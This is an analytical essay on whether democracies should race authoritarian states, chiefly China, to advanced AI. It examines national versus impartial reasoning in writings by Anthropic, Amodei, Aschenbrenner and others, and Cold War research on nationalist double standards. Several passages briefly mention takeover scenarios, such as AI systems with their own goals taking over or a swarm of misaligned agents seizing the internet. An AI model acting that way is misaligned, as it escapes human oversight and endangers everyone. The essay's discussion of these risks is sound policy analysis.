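# Better for us or better for the world? National partiality in the case for democracies racing to advanced AI

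## What is the argument that democracies should race authoritarian states to advanced AI?

States now compete over artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China. Many politicians, company executives and analysts, most of them American, hold that democracies must build the most advanced systems first because control by an authoritarian state would be worse. This regime-type argument bases the case for speed on the kind of government that would control the technology. "Democracies" here usually means the United States and its allies, and "authoritarian states" usually means China. Supporters often cite the argument to oppose AI regulation at home and to support limits on selling advanced chips to China.

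The technology at stake is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set a higher bar, reserving the term for systems that match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence would surpass AGI, and might be as far above people as people are above frogs, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

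A state races when it bases its decisions about speed and safety on the aim of reaching advanced AI before its rivals. A company that builds quickly because customers want the product is not racing in this sense. A racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. It seeks a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all other states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the word "race" would not make sense without such an advantage to win, since there would be no finishing line and the losers could catch up later, as they can with GDP.

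### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI, meaning AGI or something close to it, is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. An authoritarian rival is racing to build it, or will race.
4. Control by that rival would be worse than control by a democracy.
5. Racing reduces the danger of the rival's control by more than it adds in other dangers.

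Therefore democracies should race.

The first four premises resemble the assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find behind most calls to race, though their version of premise 4 concerns one country's security and prosperity. Premise 5 is not on their list, and they spend most of their paper attacking it.

Premise 1 makes the argument urgent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect it within a decade. If AGI were a century off, few people would give up much safety today to get it sooner.

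Premise 2 is a conjecture about what happens next, which Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. In this scenario, AI systems eventually do most AI research. Progress then compounds, so even a small lead at that point keeps growing. The leader uses its lead to build weapons and defences that its rivals cannot match, possibly including ways to neutralise their nuclear forces, and can then compel them to stop their own AI programmes. The conjecture assumes that the leader can keep its own AI systems under control.

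The first state to build advanced AI might not gain dominance, for several reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI development as a ladder of capability levels. A state on rung 30 might dominate a state on rung 15 but not one on rung 29, and staying many rungs ahead is hard when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. Very rapid self-improvement would widen the gap but also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no state would hold the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard any of this as conclusive. The premise is only that the first holder *may* dominate, and a modest probability of that could be enough to persuade a government to race.

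The evidence for premise 3 is weaker than its popularity suggests. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and groups associated with the United States. There is some evidence for the premise, since Amadori and colleagues count the Chinese technology company Alibaba among the firms that openly aim at superintelligence. A company's aim does not show that the state is racing, but the premise also covers a rival that *will* race. This is easier to believe, partly because an American race would give Beijing a reason to start one.

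### Why racing can look rational, and what it risks

The reasoning behind premise 5 can be set out as a game between two states, each of which either races or holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the outcomes roughly, and only the order of the scores matters. The table shows one state's scores, first as advocates of racing see them and then after each of two corrections.

| Payoff to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
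|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After also doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, with 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if it races. But if both states race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get by both holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, racing and holding back both score 3 if the rival holds back. Racing is still never the worse choice on these numbers, since it scores 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on a further claim, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make, that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race and can lower the odds further through agreements or deterrence. They set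 aside the possibility that a race could end in human extinction. If it could, and extinction is worse than defeat, the score for "both race" might fall below zero, and holding back would then be right even against a rival committed to racing.

The dangers they have in mind would kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI systems with goals of their own might take over. Whoever controls aligned systems, which act as their makers intend, might misuse them. A state that feared defeat might attack before its rival could win. Two slower routes to disaster are a cascade of social disruptions and a gradual handover of power to machines. They point out that even a complete technical solution to alignment would remove only the first of these five dangers.

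Advocates of racing reply that alignment researchers may need the most capable systems to study them, so slower development would slow safety work too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reached a wide audience in Washington, adds that a country with a healthy lead can use some of those months for safety work when the time matters most. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work, because it requires that Washington want to use its lead for safety, and that China neither strike first nor refuse the terms that followed.

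That table gives scores for only two states, though a lost war or a runaway AI system would affect every other country too.

### Worse for whom?

The word "worse" in premise 4 can mean worse for us, the citizens of the country deciding whether to race; worse for us and our allies; or worse for people in general, including the citizens of neutral countries and of China itself. Speakers easily switch between these meanings because participants in American debate often assume that all three claims are true, but each claim needs its own evidence.

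Judging by an impartial standard means giving everyone's interests equal weight, whatever their nationality. This standard rests on cosmopolitanism, the moral view that every human being matters equally. National partiality means giving extra weight to the interests of one's own country or fellow citizens, and bloc partiality means doing the same for a group of allied countries. Most people show some national partiality in ordinary life, and philosophers disagree about how far it is justified.

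Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction within the case for racing. In what they call AGI Racing, a nation should race if doing so serves its own interest. On a cosmopolitan view of morality, the separate claim that it *morally* should race depends on its victory being much better for the world. They suggest someone might believe this because liberal democracies seem less likely to use a decisive strategic advantage for bad ends, and might instead leave other states largely alone or spread liberal democracy.

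They argue against the self-interest version because it is "less demanding". An American who holds it has to show that Chinese dominance would be bad for Americans, which is not hard. She doesn't have to show how an American government with unmatched power would treat Indonesians or Nigerians. Someone who holds the moral version does have to show this, and also that the difference between the two victors would be large.

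Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by ten percentage points and adds two points to the chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Racing is then a good bet for a given person only if Chinese dominance, compared with what would happen otherwise, is more than a fifth as bad for that person as the catastrophe. An American may well think it is, since she would lose self-government. A Peruvian might face a dominant foreign power in either case, so his loss would be the difference between living under American and under Chinese dominance, which could be large or small. If authoritarian control would bring permanent surveillance and repression to every country, he has nearly as much reason to fear it as she has. If it would mostly mean different trading terms and a different set of favoured governments, the added risk of catastrophe makes racing a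 bad bet for him.

An impartial judge has to count the interests of everyone in the world. About one in twenty-five people is American, and roughly one in six is a Chinese citizen. A calculation of American interests leaves out Chinese citizens altogether, although they already live under the government in question.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that their arguments against the self-interest version also undermine the moral one. This seems mostly right, because a catastrophe that hurt the winner would hurt everyone else too. But either version can hold without the other. A race might benefit the country that wins it while harming the rest of the world. A country could also, at least in principle, owe it to others to run a race that isn't worth the risk for itself.

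### The race in late 2026

The argument has supporters at the top of government and industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have each said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI before authoritarian ones. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's own version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not mention democracy.

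The United States is ahead of China in AI. Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what AI models can do, has come from an American developer. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a gap ranging from four to fourteen months. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, put the lag at six and a half months in late 2026.

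Other measures make the contest look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. The two kinds of figure can both be right, because when all the leading models score close together, a few per cent can separate systems released half a year apart. The gap also varies by skill. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that when British and American government testers examined the Chinese model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

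China stays this close with far fewer advanced chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much AI computing power, which on its own should put China about thirteen months behind. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at about seven. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, accounts for much of the difference between the expected lag and the actual gap. American companies have since tightened their defences against it, and Washington has restricted Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen to nine months.

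People draw opposite lessons from a lead of this size. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, concluded from a lead of six to nine months that every month counts. Amodei, who called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, treated the lead as the limit on how much democracies could slow without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, she writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and the implicit answer seemed to be that a larger lead is always better. If so, premise 5 could justify racing however far ahead democracies are and however small the danger of losing.

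## Where do these arguments move from what is good for the world to what is good for one country?

People who want democracies to lead in AI often begin with the good of humanity and end with advice for the American government. This reasoning can be sound, but it needs a bridging premise, a claim that connects a gain for one group with a gain for everyone. A mayor who asks for a new fire station because the whole county needs one is relying on the premise that its engines will drive out to every village. In the regime-type argument, the premise has to connect an American or allied lead with the interests of outsiders, the people whom the leading state's AI would affect but who have no vote in that state. Some writers state such a premise and defend it. Others leave it out, and readers who already believe it may not notice.

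### From humanity to national security

The fullest recent version of the argument is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The paper describes two possible futures for competition between the United States and China, and recommends tighter controls on chips, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI.

Anthropic begins with its mission to ensure that "humanity navigates the transition to transformative AI safely and beneficially". It argues that if regimes that use AI for repression lead the field, a good outcome becomes less likely both for "those regimes' own citizens" and for everyone else. It then discusses military uses, imagining that a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at finding software vulnerabilities as its own Claude Mythos Preview. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could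 then have used the model to get further into "critical American infrastructure". Anthropic's stated policy objective is a lead that would prevent authoritarian leadership and protect "the national security interests of the US and other democracies". Within a few pages, its justification for the lead has narrowed from everyone's interests to those of some countries' citizens.

American and global interests overlap a good deal. Hospitals and banks in poor countries run much of the same software as American ones, and in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario Chinese military hackers gain access to infrastructure in the United States "and most countries around the world". This is a brief bridging premise, because it makes a danger to Americans a danger to nearly everyone. The interests overlap less on trade. Anthropic counts greater American leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition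 and trade as a benefit of a commanding lead. Safety rules that China accepted under pressure might help people everywhere, but trade concessions might do little more than move money from one country to another, which an impartial judge would not count as a gain.

Anthropic does return to the interests of humanity, writing that its concerns are "specifically with the risks to humanity posed by any powerful authoritarian political systems". This locates the danger in the form of government, whatever the country, so the same worry would apply to an American ally that turned authoritarian. But to compare the two outcomes, an outsider would also need to know how she would fare under an American government that was one or two years ahead of everyone else in AI, and Anthropic says little about this beyond expecting democratic values to shape the technology.

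In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives more space to the impartial reasons. He fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship", and he thinks the most likely victims of the CCP's AI-enabled repression are the Chinese people, who, he adds, have no voice in what their government does. Yet when he argues against selling chips to the CCP, he warns that it could use them to "build an AI totalitarian state and possibly conquer us militarily". Both dangers may be real, but the first would harm Chinese people and the second would harm "us", so a Peruvian has reason to weigh them differently from an American.

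In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen moves more abruptly from what is good for the world to what is good for the West. He opens with what AI could do for every child, patient and scientist, then spends most of the essay answering fears about the technology. His last warning is that China might achieve global dominance in AI while the United States and the West do not, and his remedy is Ronald Reagan's Cold War formula, "We win, they lose." He connects a Western victory to the good of the world by saying that Beijing sees AI as a means of controlling populations and intends to spread that model abroad through the networks it builds and the loans it makes. If this is true, people in the countries that borrow from China also have a stake in the outcome.

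In other cases it is unclear who is supposed to benefit. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. This could be read as a warning about America or about the world, so an American and a humanitarian might both agree with it while understanding it differently.

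### From democracies to America

The United States is one democracy among many, so "democracies" and "America" are not interchangeable. In *2028*, Anthropic holds that responsibility for shaping the technology should rest with "democratically elected governments". Elsewhere it notes that many people in Congress and the Trump administration support export controls and the export of American AI, and it hopes that through these policies "democracies can secure a commanding lead". Anthropic thus presents selling American products as a way for democracies to lead.

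In the favourable scenario, every frontier laboratory is in the United States, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the world economy runs on American AI. Anthropic credits Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands for the chips and chipmaking machines, and it expects a coalition to set global norms. It does not explain how the coalition's members would settle their disagreements, or whether the Dutch or South Korean governments could stop Washington from using a frontier system in a way they opposed.

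American officials answer to American voters, so an American lead in AI would be a lead for democracies in general only if one of two further claims held. Either the other democracies would have a real say over how the United States uses its AI, or American voters and courts would restrain their government abroad much as other democracies would wish. People who prefer Western AI sometimes argue that a democracy offers legal redress when something goes wrong. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, doubts that Americans can keep relying on this. A Kenyan with a complaint against an American system would find American courts much harder to use than an American would.

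Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays include one called "The free world must prevail", ended the series by insisting that the core infrastructure for AGI "must be controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East". He was reasonably worried about huge data centres in autocratic Gulf states. But the objection to a dictator is an equally good reason to put the infrastructure in Canada or Norway, so it does not by itself show that America in particular should control it.

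Aschenbrenner does propose something for other countries. The United States and its close democratic allies would pool their resources and make an offer to a wider group that includes non-democracies. They would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with these countries and promise not to use it to attack them. In return, the countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. An outsider would want such a promise, but would have to ask who could enforce it against a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

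In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a more equal coalition. Its members would share chips and chip-making machines freely, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI and reject AI-powered repression at home. This goes some way towards leadership by several democracies rather than one, because a country with its own supply of chips can build its own AI systems. Each nation would retain "full authority over its own affairs", which protects members from interference but also leaves the American government with sole legal authority over the companies that now build the strongest models.

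The Trump administration has mostly not claimed to act for democracies in general. Its 2025 AI plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" by the United States. The plan treats American dominance as an aim in its own right, so its argument does not shift from the world's good to one country's, though readers may still reject the aim.

AI systems may also not divide neatly into American and Chinese ones. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese AI system "fanciful at best". His example is the American company Perplexity, which lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and once offered a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that had been retrained to remove censorship. If American companies can adapt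 Chinese models to suit their customers, users can infer less about a model's values from the nationality of its first developer than Anthropic's scenarios suggest.

### From a group of allies to the whole world

Most people live outside the United States and its allies. Writers who treat a victory for these countries as a victory for humanity therefore need a premise about how it would affect everyone else.

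Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a Chinese lead as a "grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*. He argues that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if those risks never materialized, China could "militarily dominate democracies". The alignment reason supports a claim about the world, because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten people everywhere. But it depends on American laboratories being more careful than Chinese ones, which is hard to reconcile with the incidents at OpenAI and at Anthropic itself that Amodei describes in the same essay. The military reason concerns democracies, so it leaves open whether China would also dominate countries such as Vietnam or Egypt, and whether their people would be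 worse off than under a dominant United States.

Amodei's older answer is to share the gains. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to other countries in exchange for their support. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns against superintelligence, discusses this strategy, which Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the "entente". Tegmark also describes people in the AI safety community who regard superintelligence as inevitable and conclude that their own group should build it first. Anyone who reasons this way about a company or a country would need to show that outsiders should trust it, since members of every other group could say the same of their own.

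The later plan for a coalition comes closer to linking national and global interests impartially. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country that met the coalition's standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he writes. He also hopes that coordination would help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries. Entry would depend on how a government behaves, not on nationality, so China could qualify by giving up AI-powered repression.

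Governments choose whether to join the coalition, but in an autocracy the people harmed by staying out do not choose their government. Amodei wants membership to be increasingly attractive and the disadvantages of remaining outside to be clear. He does not propose to withhold medicines from anyone. But he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his plan would spread AI's economic gains faster inside the coalition than outside it. If new treatments reached an excluded country five years late, some of its people would die because of a decision made by a government they cannot remove. An impartial defender of the plan has to count those deaths. The plan might still be justified if the pressure ended repressive regimes sooner or kept them from gaining permanent control, but that is a prediction about how dictators respond to pressure, and it needs evidence.

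Anthropic's scenarios contain a smaller example of the same problem. In the unfavourable future, Chinese companies sell cheap and effective AI across much of the Global South, and Anthropic treats this as a loss because it would give Beijing influence over those markets. In the favourable future, Chinese firms hardly compete outside a few autocracies. A shopkeeper in Lagos might prefer the first future, because she could choose between American and Chinese products and competition would keep prices down. But she might also come to depend on a supplier that passes her data to a foreign government, or that her own government uses to watch her. An impartial judge would weigh the cheaper service against those dangers, whereas Anthropic mentions the low prices mainly to explain how Beijing would win.

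Governments in poorer countries are unlikely to accept that the interests of one bloc are their own. McFaul, who supports the democratic side, warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that developing countries will not sort themselves into blue and red economic blocs. He thinks lectures from Washington will do little if Chinese firms offer cheaper AI models or money for roads and airports, especially if the United States has nothing to offer instead. This is evidence that the premise linking one bloc's good to the world's is not yet obvious to the people it is meant to reassure, though it does not prove that poorer countries would be right to buy from Chinese firms.

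Some critics object to thinking in blocs at all. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum complains in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* that Amodei sees nations in competition where he should see a human family, and that he never mentions the United Nations. Povolny argues that "us vs. them" framing obscures the real priority, which is AI that serves people of every nationality. These critics are right that everyone's interests count on an impartial view, but that does not settle what to do. Someone who cares equally about every person could still conclude that a coalition of democracies is the best available way to protect them all. Whether other countries get any say is a separate question. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that decisions in Washington and Beijing could determine how the rest of the world governs AI.

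### Two outcomes where there could be more

Many versions of the argument compare only two futures. In a 2024 newspaper article, Sam Altman described one world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and another in which authoritarians use it to cement their power. He wrote that there was "no third option". A writer who offers only two futures can win the argument for one just by showing that the other is terrible.

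In *2028*, Anthropic compares a commanding American lead with a future that its introduction describes as an "authoritarian triumph". In the detailed version of this second future, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, but China gains by putting AI to use faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. On model quality, the measure that Anthropic considers most important, this future looks much like 2026, when Chinese models were roughly half a year behind. Anthropic could reply that the same gap matters more when the models are far more powerful. Even so, the comparison is between a large American lead and a small one, so it provides no direct evidence about a world in which China wins.

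Ding lists the two scenarios among seven assumptions he disputes in Anthropic's paper, and compares them to the false dichotomies of religious fanatics. He shares the worry about AI and surveillance, but considers it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He thinks this repeats a familiar mistake. American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who conclude that a Chinese-style internet should be no more likely to increase digital repression among governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. The precedent weakens the claim that exported technology spreads its maker's politics, though it is less relevant to governments that already want to repress their people and would welcome better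 tools.

Ding's other objections concern timing. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and believes that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies with uses across the economy, and found that they took much longer to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also denies that China would necessarily adopt AI faster than the United States, and points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, nothing that happens by 2028 will settle the world's political future, and there will be time for outcomes that Anthropic leaves out. A reader of his newsletter replied that he gives too little thought to AI systems that improve their successors. Ding does discuss the possibility, citing an OpenAI team of three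 engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after their AI agents. If Amodei is right that AI's growing ability to build its own successors has sped up progress drastically since the summer, Anthropic's case for urgency is stronger now than it was in May.

*2028* leaves out the possibility of a balance of power, in which neither side can dominate the other. Amodei considers it in *The Adolescence of Technology* but doubts that it would last, because a country whose AI designs the next generation of AI could keep pulling ahead. Even if it did last, he fears a world like Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, divided into autocratic spheres whose populations would find it very hard to overthrow their rulers. This is a serious impartial reason to fear parity, but it supports an American lead only if that lead would loosen autocrats'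 hold on their own people. Amodei thinks a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses", but he also thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. If the coalition kept its lead and left China alone, more than a billion people might live under the same system as they would under a balance of power.

The comparison also leaves out shared control, in which rival states jointly limit or manage the most powerful systems and neither dictates terms to the other. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but it believes they have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage, and it describes a lead as a precondition for "favorable terms". Ding replies that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation, particularly if governments one day need devices on the chips to verify an agreement. *Anthropic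 CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times by a freelance policy adviser, similarly objects to Amodei's language, arguing that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after he has called it a "grave danger". The letter also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. The study did not cover the leaders who would negotiate, but if its finding applies to them as well, writers who leave shared control out of their comparison make it a little harder to achieve.

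Neither scenario includes a race that nobody wins. Anthropic recognises that a close race would push companies to release models with fewer safety tests, but concludes that the American lead should be larger. Ding doubts that a large lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding teams to a race increases the danger when capability matters little to who wins, but can reduce it when capability matters more.

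By September, Amodei had made the missing outcome central to his case, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet, and that the damage could grow from there. His plan ends with global coordination that includes authoritarian governments as far as possible. He had already admitted, in a passage quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*, that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. On this point the 2026 essays improve on the two scenarios, but they still resolve the tension in favour of staying ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his position as ruling out any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

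Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks a contradiction remains. Amodei fears that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that the same systems would obey states. The charge is somewhat unfair, because Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead is that Chinese projects might fail to align their systems. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he questions what a lead would consist of. A country could have the best model but fewer factories or robots, and a narrow lead might vanish with the next release. He also describes how everyone could lose even if no AI escapes control. In a 2025 report he cites, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. A larger American lead, which Anthropic presents as the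 safe outcome, could therefore provoke such an attack.

### Eight statements and the premises they need

The table lists statements from both sides and shows whose interests each one concerns. The last column gives what else would have to be true for the statement to support a national lead on impartial grounds.

| Statement | Made by | Whose interests | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
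| Authoritarian leadership in AI would be worse for "those regimes' own citizens" and everybody else | Anthropic | Impartial | The same people would do better under an American lead |
| "protecting the national security interests of the US and other democracies" | Anthropic | Bloc | What makes these countries safer makes others safer too |
| A Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world" | Amodei, quoted by Bauschard | Impartial | China would treat countries outside the democratic bloc worse than the United States would |
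| The Chinese people are "most likely to suffer" | Amodei | Impartial | An American lead would reduce repression inside China |
| "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join" | Amodei | Impartial | People whose governments stay out lose less than others gain |
| AGI infrastructure "must be controlled by America" | Aschenbrenner | National | American control serves outsiders better than control by another democracy, or by several |
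| "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | Trump administration | National | A dominant United States would use its power for the good of others |
| AI can be an "international public good" | Chinese government | Impartial | China would share AI even when sharing cost it an advantage |

A claim can concern everyone without supporting a race to advanced AI. For example, most people could accept that AI-enabled repression would be terrible for Chinese citizens but doubt that American dominance would spare them from it.

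### The same reading of Chinese official texts

The Chinese government also appeals to the interests of humanity. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, describes AI as a potential international public good and calls for more help to developing countries. On its face, the plan is more impartial than most American official language, and it does not claim that the world needs China to reach AGI first. This fits Rendall and colleagues' finding that Beijing does not obviously talk as if it were racing to superintelligence.

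The plan also calls for respect for national sovereignty, which shifts the benefit from people to states. If each government decides how to use AI within its borders, a fair distribution among governments can leave some people with nothing but better surveillance. Anthropic describes how security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Residents there gain little from a principle that protects their government against outside criticism. To argue from equal rights for states to equal concern for people, Beijing would have to assume that governments represent the people they rule, and supporters of the regime-type argument deny that China's government does.

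Chinese officials often speak for the developing countries of the Global South, a group to which they say China belongs. These countries contain most of the world's people, so they represent humanity better than the United States and its allies do. But a country that buys its AI from China has different interests from China's. It might want low prices, control over its own data and the freedom to change suppliers, and China's statements of solidarity don't guarantee any of these.

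Texts written for domestic purposes are more openly national. China's 2017 AI development plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and a means of protecting national security, and sets the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These aims do not contradict the promise of a public good, since a country can lead in a technology and share it. But because of them, outsiders should judge the promise by what Beijing gives away at some sacrifice to itself, and judge an American promise to share the same way.

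Chinese officials also present two futures. At the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new global organisation for cooperation, which China wanted to host. The choices did not include an arrangement that neither Washington nor Beijing led.

Chinese state media made the national interest explicit when they responded to *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and to shut China out of global AI governance. An impartial critic could fairly object to a monopoly on frontier AI because Nigerians and Peruvians would have no share in it either, but the newspaper's complaint, as Alberto quotes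 it, is about China's exclusion.

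## Does nationality shape how people judge the two kinds of regime?

American and Chinese officials both describe their own country's lead in AI as good for everyone, and both may be sincere. Since the Cold War, psychologists have studied how people judge the same conduct by their own country and by a rival. Their findings are relevant to premise 4 of the regime-type argument, that control by an authoritarian rival would be worse, because the premise predicts how two governments would behave. Most people who defend it in public are citizens of one of the two countries. If nationality sways their judgment, their agreement is weaker evidence for the premise than it seems.

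### Cold War studies of the double standard

In 1960 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke fluent Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union and talked to people there. His 1961 account, *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations*, describes Soviet citizens who thought that America was the aggressor, that its government deceived and exploited its people, and that its policy verged on madness. Americans thought the same of the Soviet Union. He also described American schoolchildren looking at a photograph of a Russian road lined with young trees. One child guessed that the trees hid what lay beyond the road, and another that planting them made work for prisoners. The children thought that American roads had trees for shade or to keep the dust down.

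Bronfenbrenner's account was one traveller's report with no sample, and nobody knows how freely strangers spoke to an American visitor. Two countries can also accuse each other of the same thing when only one of them is right. Baroch (1982) argued in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that it was a mistake to treat the Soviet Union as a mirror image of the United States, and that this mistake had produced illusions, including hopes of détente.

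Stuart Oskamp, another American psychologist, tested the idea in a study published in 1965. He gave American students descriptions of actions that both superpowers had taken, such as setting up rocket bases near the other's borders, and asked how favourably they viewed each one. The descriptions were identical or nearly identical except for the country's name. Students viewed the actions more favourably when the United States had taken them.

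Three years later, Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard*, asked 320 first-year students to rate 50 such actions and looked for groups of actions that students tended to rate alike. For both countries, the main group was warlike or hostile acts, so the students had a common idea of hostility that they could apply to either side. Three smaller groups overlapped little between the two countries, which suggests that students otherwise thought about American and Soviet conduct in different terms.

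The pattern lasted until the end of the Cold War. Burn and Oskamp surveyed adults at an American community college for *Ingroup Biases and the U.S.-Soviet Conflict* (1989) and found that they interpreted governments' actions in ways that preserved a good opinion of the United States and a bad one of the Soviet Union. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) reports a replication that reused some of Oskamp's statements and added newer ones. American and French-Canadian university students both showed a double standard, but it was stronger among the Americans. Gender, education and party made little difference.

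A double standard can be justified. Students in 1965 knew that the Soviet Union had crushed an uprising in Hungary nine years earlier, and this could reasonably have affected their view of a Soviet base. Canadians had no national loyalty to the United States, so the fact that Americans were more lenient towards it than Canadians were probably reflects attachment to their own country. The double standard that both groups shared is harder to interpret. It could be a fair reading of the Soviet record, or it could be bloc partiality, since Canada was an American ally. A sample of Soviet students would have helped, but the Soviet Union did not allow that kind of research.

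### Experiments since the Cold War

More recent experiments use larger and more varied samples, and several cover China. They suggest that people easily turn conflicts of interest into moral judgements. In *Just business?*, Pomeroy and Rathbun (2024) told Americans about a fictional state developing nuclear weapons, varying its military capability, its past behaviour and how far its interests diverged. All three factors made respondents see the state as more threatening and morally worse, and the moral judgement helped to produce the sense of threat. In two further experiments, American and Russian respondents condemned an attack on a third country whether the attacker wanted oil for its economy or water that its people needed. Because the state was fictional, Americans could not hold its nationality against it. If differing interests alone make a state seem wicked, some of the moral case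 against a real rival may come from the rivalry.

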